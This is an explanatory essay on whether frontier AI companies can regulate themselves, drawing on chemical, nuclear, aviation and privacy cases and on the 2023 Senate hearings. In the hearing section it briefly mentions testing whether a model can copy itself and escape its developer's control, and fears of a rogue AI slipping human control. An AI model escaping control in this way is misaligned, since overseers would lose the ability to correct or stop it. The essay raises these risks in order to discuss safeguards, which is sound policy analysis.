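# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI and the case for limited government rules

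## Why companies might not police themselves, and how rules can go too far

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and other data. The models can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in many fields, whereas older systems did one job, such as recommending videos. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by an international group of experts, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and finds that it has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

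Frontier AI companies have worked mostly under rules they wrote themselves, alongside the laws on contracts, crimes and accidents that apply to any business. Since 2023, Americans have argued over whether the companies' promises are enough and what government could require without doing more harm than good.

The argument is mainly about rare and very large harms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines frontier models by their potential for such harm. A model qualifies if it could, for example, let a non-expert make a biological weapon or give someone the means for a catastrophic cyberattack. The word "could" matters because a developer may not find out what a model can do until after training it. Once the model is in use, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse and can lose control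 of copies altogether. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within a week users had posted it on several public websites.

### From promises to permits

Self-regulation means that companies, alone or as an industry, set, monitor and enforce their own rules. In frontier AI, it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires, and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards each one triggers. A typical rule is that if tests show a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and monitor how people use the model. In pure self-regulation, the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

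With an independent audit, the developer no longer makes the last of those judgments alone. An outside body checks whether the developer does what its framework, or the law, requires. If the audit is voluntary, though, the developer picks the auditor and can end the arrangement.

Under co-regulation, companies write or apply the detailed rules while a government body checks compliance and can punish violations. American stockbrokers already work this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose something similar for AI. Government would set the goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance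 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make joining optional. A developer certified by a government-authorized private body as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model. Private overseers would compete for clients under either scheme, so a developer might choose the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but much would still depend on how well government supervised the overseers.

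A stricter law would mandate safety standards and let a government authority fine offenders, publish their names or bar them from the market. Licensing tries to prevent breaches by requiring a company to get government permission before it builds or releases a system. Anderljung and colleagues compare a license to release a model with the approval of a new drug, and a license to build one with the special certificate for experimental aircraft. They see a case for licensing development because thieves could steal a model, or the company's own staff could be using it, before its release. But they would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk. They consider self-regulation an important first step, but probably not enough.

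In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make rules, but a federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly in a statute. *Federal Preemption*, by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that it can also do so by implication, through a law's structure and purpose. Some federal laws set a floor and let states demand more. If a new federal law instead sets a low ceiling that states can't exceed, it can reduce the total amount of regulation by overriding states that had gone further.

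### Why a careful company may still do too little

Suppose a developer can run a safety test that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $500 million and people outside the company $5 billion. All these numbers are invented.

Cutting the chance by one percentage point saves the developer an expected $5 million (1% of $500 million), a quarter of what the test costs. It saves society as a whole an expected $55 million (1% of $5.5 billion), nearly three times the cost. A developer that counts only its own money therefore skips a test that is worth doing, even if it is neither reckless nor dishonest.

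The obvious remedy is liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm one has caused. It often rests on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. If a court would make the developer pay the outsiders' $5 billion too, the developer faces the full $55 million and runs the test. But liability may fall short when the harm is large. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the companies that build on it and the user. The developer may also be unable to pay. A company with $1.5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the test is worth at most $15 million to it, and it skips the test again. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as the standard argument for compulsory insurance,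 since an insurer that can observe companies' precautions will charge careless ones higher annual premiums. The paper reports strong evidence of the problem, and some evidence for the remedy, from environmental accidents. It is unclear whether insurers could judge an AI developer's precautions equally well.

Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to test. Suppose the test delays a release by a month, and $50 million in profit goes to a rival that did not wait. Testing now costs the developer $70 million, more than the $55 million at stake even under full liability. Most of that $50 million is not a loss to society, because the customers bought a similar product elsewhere. If every developer had to run the test, each would largely keep its customers. This gives a company a respectable reason to ask for a law that binds it, though the reason is weaker if the rival is abroad and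 beyond the law's reach.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing what developers do. Companies disclose little about their training data, sometimes for good reasons such as security, and the leading ones use internal systems more capable than any the public can examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardized audits. If customers cannot tell which developers are careful, they have no reason to pay those developers more.

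When customers can tell how safe an AI is, the market gives its developer some incentive to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to firms which build products on its AI. Those firms bear costs when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the developer recovers part of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition among the firms generally increases that spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* even describes conditions under which companies that compete on safety spend too much on it. These results are theoretical, and the model of the AI market assumes that the client firms are all alike. Still, they are a fair reason to leave some problems to the market, such as a coding assistant that annoys its buyers. They are a much weaker reason to rely on the market to prevent the $5 billion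 in harm in the example, which falls on people who never bought anything.

### Four ways a rule can go too far

None of this shows that any particular rule is worth having. Regulation overreaches when it does more harm than it prevents, or when it gives government more power than the problem requires. Overreach takes four forms, which need different remedies.

A rule can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a rule requires the same $20 million test of 100 small developers, and the worst accident at each would cost society $100 million in total. If the test again cuts the chance of that accident from 2% to 1%, each developer spends $20 million to prevent an expected $1 million of harm. Together they spend $2 billion to prevent an expected $100 million of harm, so the rule wastes $1.9 billion.

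| Who runs the test, and whose losses count | Cost of testing | Expected harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large developer, its own losses only | $20 million | $5 million | −$15 million |
| One large developer, everyone's losses | $20 million | $55 million | +$35 million |
| 100 small developers, everyone's losses | $2 billion | $100 million | −$1.9 billion |

With these numbers, the test pays for itself only where an accident would cost at least $2 billion in total, so the reasoning that supports the rule also supports limiting it to those cases. Federal agencies are supposed to do this kind of calculation before they issue major rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes their duty to quantify costs and benefits where feasible, both for the rule and for reasonable alternatives. For frontier AI, the hard part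 is estimating the 2% and the 1%, which nobody knows. Lawmakers who write requirements directly into a statute don't have to do the calculation. Some costs are also easy to miss. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise spending on safety, but they lower the profit from adopting AI and so may slow its spread.

**Entrenching large firms.** A requirement that costs $20 million to meet is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business, so large firms can gain from a burden that falls on everyone. A further risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), large technology firms often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different technology will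 struggle to comply. Ball notes that capture can happen without corruption, since regulators who know less than the engineers they oversee tend to defer to them. But he also thinks that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, which is in some tension with the account in *Law Proofing the Future*. Anderljung and colleagues suggest protections including independent experts, a waiting period before officials may work for companies they regulated, and subsidies for small developers' compliance costs. The simplest protection is to exempt small developers, which requires defining who counts as small.

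Rules tied to a fixed number can soon become obsolete. A common example is a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a stated number of calculations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as simple but imprecise. They stand in for danger because more computing tends to produce a more capable model. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10²⁵ calculations, in April 2025, and projected 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For a threshold ten times higher, it estimated 2 models, rising to 81 over the same period. These figures count models, not companies, so they do not show how many small firms the rule would reach. A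 threshold can also miss models it should cover, because developers have learned to improve a model by having it compute for longer while it answers, which a count of training calculations leaves out.

Ball would therefore regulate the company rather than the model, since companies change more slowly. Another option is to let an agency revise the threshold as the technology changes. That would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would give officials more discretion, which is the remaining worry.

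**Officials could abuse their power over releases.** An official who can hold up a release worth billions of dollars can ask for things unrelated to safety, such as favorable treatment of the government in the model's answers. Ball worries more about outside pressure on the official. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and other politically influential groups, and a central regulator would give them all a single "legal chokepoint" at which to lobby. They might seek, for instance, a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball argues that elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. His objection is strongest against a general regulator with broad discretion. It is weaker against a narrow statute that requires a developer to publish a safety framework and report accidents, because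 an official who cannot withhold permission has less leverage. Companies' financial incentives remain a problem despite these dangers, so the practical question is how much power a given safeguard needs.

### What a congressional hearing can establish

Much of the American debate took place in congressional hearings, which are normally public meetings where a House or Senate committee gathers information. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes hearings on possible legislation, the work of the executive branch, alleged wrongdoing and presidential nominees, and says they often overlap.

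The committee invites witnesses. In the House, they generally file written testimony in advance and then summarize it briefly aloud (Davis 2008, *House Committee Hearings*). Members then ask questions. Under the rules set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, each member has five minutes with each witness, though a committee can allow more. The printed record may also include a good deal of material that was not spoken at the hearing. For the Senate, Heitshusen lists written answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who did not appear.

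A hearing transcript is good evidence of what a company or a senator was willing to say in public on a certain date, and of the reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence that their claims were true. The chair has wide latitude over how a hearing runs, many witnesses have a stake in the outcome, and five minutes of questioning is a short time to test a technical claim. Witnesses in investigations are more likely than others to testify under oath, but even an honest witness can make a wrong forecast. If an executive testifies that the company tests every model before release, the transcript proves only that the executive said so. Checking whether the company ran the tests requires the results, an audit, or an account of what happened when something went wrong.

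## What earlier industries showed, 1979 to 2022

Frontier AI is too new to compare its safety record under different rules, so both sides of the American debate draw evidence from older industries. Witnesses before Congress later compared AI to nuclear power, aviation and the early internet. Researchers and investigators have counted the accidents, pollution or lost investment in several of those industries, and the results do not all support the same side.

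### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public that viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and no company could fix that by being careful on its own. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the country's chemicals, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

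The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered companies' practices rather than their results. A member had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year members graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so after ten years.

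The program could still have worked, because executives might shame laggards at meetings and companies might learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. It could also have failed, because companies might join for the good name and then relax. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested both possibilities on 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Plants above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. They then checked whether members of the program improved faster on this measure than non-members.

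Companies that joined the program were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly after 1990. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are fairly confident that members improved no faster, but much less confident that members improved more slowly. Members may also have reported their emissions more scrupulously, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but that total is not evidence that the program worked, because the pace picked up after 1990 only among companies outside it.

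Later studies found worse results for pollution and better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to correct for companies' choosing whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants of non-members, in a period when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, though both methods found one.

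One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbors. If so, Responsible Care helped with harms that already cost companies money but not with those that fell on outsiders. One would expect the same pattern given the incentives of the AI developer that skipped a $20 million test.

The association later added outside verification and a system for disciplining companies that fell short, as its critics had asked, and King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, thinks the changes helped. Two studies that isolated the certification requirement, mandatory from 2005, are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program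 from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

Neither result proves that the effect was zero, but an outside audit evidently doesn't guarantee better results. The codes themselves may explain why. An auditor could confirm that a company ran a waste-reduction program even if its waste had not fallen. An audit of an AI developer's safety framework would have the same weakness if the framework committed the developer to a process but not to an outcome.

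### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Two months after that report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong motive, because another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power everywhere. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history based on well over one hundred interviews, takes its title from this situation. Rees judged the institute a surprising success.

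In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO, and gave the fullest short description of how INPO works. INPO had three things that Responsible Care at first lacked.

INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

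INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year its president showed the chief executives of all 26 utilities everyone's grades in a private room. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged better sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost that insurance.

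The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, stood behind INPO. It inspected plants itself and could order them to close, and INPO told it about serious problems that a utility failed to fix. Rees called the agency the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," and King and Lenox repeat the phrase to explain why INPO could do what the chemical association could not.

Peach Bottom, the case people usually cite for INPO's power, also shows how much INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Pennsylvania plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections. A year later it concluded that performance was still getting worse, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The reactors kept running until March 31, 1987, when the commission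 ordered them to stop.

The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the order. Stello (1988), the agency's own staff director, says in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the agency acted after confirming information early in an investigation. INPO's influence on what came next is clearer. In January 1988 its president wrote to the utility about "serious performance problems." The utility passed the letter to the agency, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin 1988). An INPO panel then condemned the utility's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure could help to remove executives, but for more than two years it had not stopped the reactors.

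INPO's leaders told the oil spill commission that over its first three decades, a typical reactor had gone from producing 63% of its maximum output to 91%, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members to compare, and federal rules tightened at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives the credit to those rules and to the activists who pressed for them. A reactor that rarely shuts down also sells more electricity, so much of what INPO asked for would have paid for itself.

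The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because INPO shows its grades only to executives, site managers and the insurer. The secrecy probably makes operators more candid, but it also means that the public has to trust INPO, much as it has to trust an AI company that summarizes its own test results. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, said that INPO was a great success as a complement to government regulation but no substitute for it.

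### When Boeing employees acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. It therefore authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees, whom the manufacturer still pays, to examine and approve technical data on the agency's behalf.

For decades this delegation appeared to work well. The oil spill commission praised it as a way for industry and government to share experts, and noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. The accident rate per flight therefore fell by more than 95%. Better engines and navigation explain much of this improvement, but delegation evidently did not prevent it. Anyone who thinks a government agency should do all its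 own testing of AI models has to account for this record.

The FAA had traditionally chosen the individual engineers who acted on its behalf. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorized the company as an organization, and Boeing selected and managed the people who gave the approvals. Boeing certified the 737 MAX under this system. The plane was the 12th derivative model of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so the FAA amended an existing certificate and focused its review on what was new.

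One new feature was software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. False sensor readings had repeatedly triggered the software on both flights.

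The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA for the plane's crashes. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), listed the causes as wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Investigators described FAA managers who overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. They also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents authorized to act for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The plane had complied with the FAA's rules, so a thorough compliance check would not necessarily have prevented the crashes.

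The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but Boeing's own admission supports the central charge of concealment. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. Congress had passed a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

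Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent. A Navy program suggests that an organization's own staff can check its work if they do not answer to the people responsible for meeting its schedule. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created separate authorities for technical approval and for safety. Managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that the technical authority had accepted. Before the change, the Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. By the time of the oil spill commission's report, it had not lost one certified under the new system.

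### What Europe's privacy law cost

None of these cases shows what happens when government demands too much. A safety rule can even reduce safety. A 1987 article on nuclear power in the magazine Regulation describes welding codes that made builders redo welds with tiny voids, even though the repair could weaken the pipe. It also argues that security checks delayed experts needed during the Three Mile Island accident. These are only examples. For measurements, critics of regulation more often turn to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

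The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and lets people see their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. The law applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Google, and to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, which the economists attribute to the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the exits alone may not have mattered much. The economists worry more about the apps that were never launched. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps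 will become popular, so launching half as many will also produce fewer popular ones. The economists estimate that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, based on a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market.

That benefit is the value people get from using apps beyond what they pay for them. It excludes the value of keeping their data private, which the law was meant to provide, and the paper acknowledges this omission. Some of the vanished apps may have survived only by collecting data that users would not have knowingly handed over, in which case their exit would count as a success. The comparison is also largely between the periods before and after the law, so it may reflect other changes in the store in 2018.

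In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in American ones. The 2018 version of the paper found that after the regulation took effect, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The version published in 2021 found larger effects for newer companies and those that relied on data.

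A relative decline can overstate the worldwide loss. If an investor moves $1 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and America grows by $2 million although total investment stays the same. The early version also covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law, and it did not measure privacy. Still, both studies suggest that small and young companies can bear much of the cost of a broad rule. They are good evidence against applying the same paperwork to every AI start-up, but much weaker evidence against a rule that covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

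### Capture, and the decision to let companies lead

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, so a rule that favors large companies would not have surprised him. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each company in a small industry gains a lot from such favors and will spend money and effort to get them. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to study the issue or organize. Politicians need votes and money, and they respond to the side that organizes to provide them.

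Stigler's examples were mostly economic rules. The federal board that controlled airline routes had not admitted any new major airlines since 1938. He also compared the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers had more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He took this as a sign that the limits reflected the balance of interests between truck users and railroads as well as the condition of the roads.

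Stigler's theory gives a reason for suspicion when a leading AI company asks for licensing. It is less useful for rules that an industry opposes. According to the oil spill commission, the American Petroleum Institute spent years persuading the federal offshore regulator not to require safety management systems, and the government announced a requirement only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In that case, the industry's influence produced too little regulation. Stigler's argument about concentrated interests also explains that outcome, but his usual remedy, giving government less to hand out, doesn't address it. Self-regulation doesn't avoid industry influence either, because a trade association already belongs to its members.

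The United States made its best-known choice in favor of private rules in July 1997, when the Clinton administration issued *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its main principle was that the private sector should lead, and another was that governments should avoid undue restrictions on internet business. Government would still provide a simple and predictable legal setting in which courts enforced contracts and agencies pursued fraud. The administration reasoned that the internet was changing too fast for detailed rules and that rules written for telephones or broadcasting would fit it badly.

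People who oppose early AI rules often point out that American internet companies went on to dominate much of the world market. The policy may well have helped, but the country also had large capital markets, strong universities and a single market of about 270 million people. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have done under stricter rules.

The framework explicitly relied on industry codes to protect privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) tested that approach directly. It surveyed websites that collected personal information and checked for four basic practices: notice, choice, access and security. Only 20% of sites in a random sample followed all four at least in part, compared with 42% of the most popular sites. A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress to legislate, but Congress had still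 not passed a general privacy law by 2022.

### When self-regulation worked, and how close AI comes

King says in his Tuck School of Business essay that an effective program needs a clear, impartial way to check whether members break its rules and a way to punish those that do. INPO had both, with help from the federal agency that backed it. A failed financial program suggests that a regulator's involvement is not enough if companies can decline its oversight. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. The SEC's chairman ended the scheme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed," according to the oil spill commission.

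The 737 MAX case shows that the people doing the checking must also be able to say no to the company that pays them. Responsible Care's better record on accidents suggests that companies need some interest of their own in the result as well. Few of these conditions arise on their own. A trade association that fines its members or shuts them out of the market may break antitrust law, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient.

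| Case | How it resembles frontier AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Much of the harm falls on outsiders, and companies write their own codes | Many more companies, and emissions that outsiders can measure |
| Nuclear power | Few operators, and rare accidents that could be very costly | Little competition, known designs, and a regulator that can close a plant |
| Aircraft | Few makers, pressure to release, and a regulator that depends on their expertise | Approval before use, and decades of accident data |
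| Apps under the GDPR | Software that companies can launch quickly and sell worldwide | A law that covers companies of every size |
| Internet commerce in 1997 | A new technology that may outgrow early rules | Mostly smaller harms, and many more companies |

Nuclear power is the most hopeful comparison for supporters of AI self-regulation, because in both industries a handful of companies could suffer for one company's mistake. But American utilities mostly did not compete for each other's customers, so a plant could shut down for repairs without losing business the way an AI developer might by delaying a release. AI also shares features of offshore drilling that worried the oil spill commission. The technology varies between companies and keeps changing, and companies may not want a competitor's engineers to see it. In 2022 no federal agency could order an AI developer to withdraw a dangerous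 model, so an AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would have had no regulator to back it up.

Another difference is that the earlier reforms followed disasters. According to Rees, the nuclear utilities behaved like separate baronies until the accident at Three Mile Island brought them together. The chemical companies acted after Bhopal, the Navy after the loss of the *Thresher*, and Congress tightened aircraft certification after 346 people had died. The AI companies would make their first joint promises before any comparable disaster, when their managers had less reason to accept inspection by rivals and the public had less evidence of what to demand.

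## 2023: executives ask Congress for regulation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring senators were asking how to regulate it. On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee opened a series of hearings on the question. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and that software trained on his speeches had read in an imitation of his voice.

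Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, believed that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The companies seemed to agree, though the witnesses at the May hearing wanted different things from Congress. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large corporations ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them," according to the hearing's official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

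### Models, uses or releases

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause significant harm to the world. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass set safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would then audit whether each model met the standards.

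Altman also wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems much more powerful than the models of 2023, and that such systems might take a long time to arrive. OpenAI was therefore asking for a license that its existing products might not have needed. It had also tested GPT-4, its latest model, for more than six months before release, so a testing rule would have changed its practices less than those of a less careful rival. None of this makes the proposal insincere. Altman took a different position before Congress in 2025.

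Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She mostly discussed current harms, such as election misinformation and discrimination in lending and hiring. Under what IBM called "precision regulation," the law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to test such systems for bias and assess how they affect people, and consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators, which could act at once, but she agreed with Senator Chris Coons's objection that they lacked money and legal powers. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether AI tools should need a license, she said some potentially should.

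Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, feared that AI would produce convincing falsehoods on a scale that could threaten democracy and that unreliable chatbots would give bad medical and psychiatric advice. He proposed a process like the approval of new drugs. Before wide release, a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. An agency, preferably at Cabinet level, would monitor products after release and could order them withdrawn.

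Marcus would let companies continue their research and release a product to a million or even 10 million people, but not to 100 million without external review. He had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Hawley that he supported the letter's spirit and that the focus should be on pausing deployment. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. Blumenthal and Senator Cory Booker doubted that anyone would stop development.

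Suppose a company uses a frontier model to build a chatbot that gives medical advice to 100 million people. Altman's agency would have examined the underlying model before its developer released it. Montgomery's rules would apply to the medical chatbot, and Marcus's reviewers would want a safety case before it reached so many people. Each approach could catch a dangerous chatbot. But if someone uses the same model to design a pathogen, Montgomery's approach would do little, because regulating uses works best when the user is a business that a regulator can find, and this person will not file an impact assessment. Hirono made a similar point in noting that one tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

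### Biological weapons and recalls

Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House four days before the July 25 hearing. At the hearing, Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making one require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which he said helped keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that existing tools could fill in some of the steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He said the government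 officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting. His opening statement gave the study's conclusions without its data, so senators could not judge how strong the trend was.

He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before public release, including tests by third parties and government security experts. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and stolen models from adversaries, and to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods. He warned that without better ways to measure danger, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp." He was open to either a new or an existing agency running the tests, but wanted rules that could change as testers learned from their mistakes.

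Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped create modern AI, feared that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves. He proposed licenses with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems whose risks were unacceptable. He calculated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100, but he did not explain the calculation at the hearing. The figure is therefore better read as a sign of his confidence than as an estimate.

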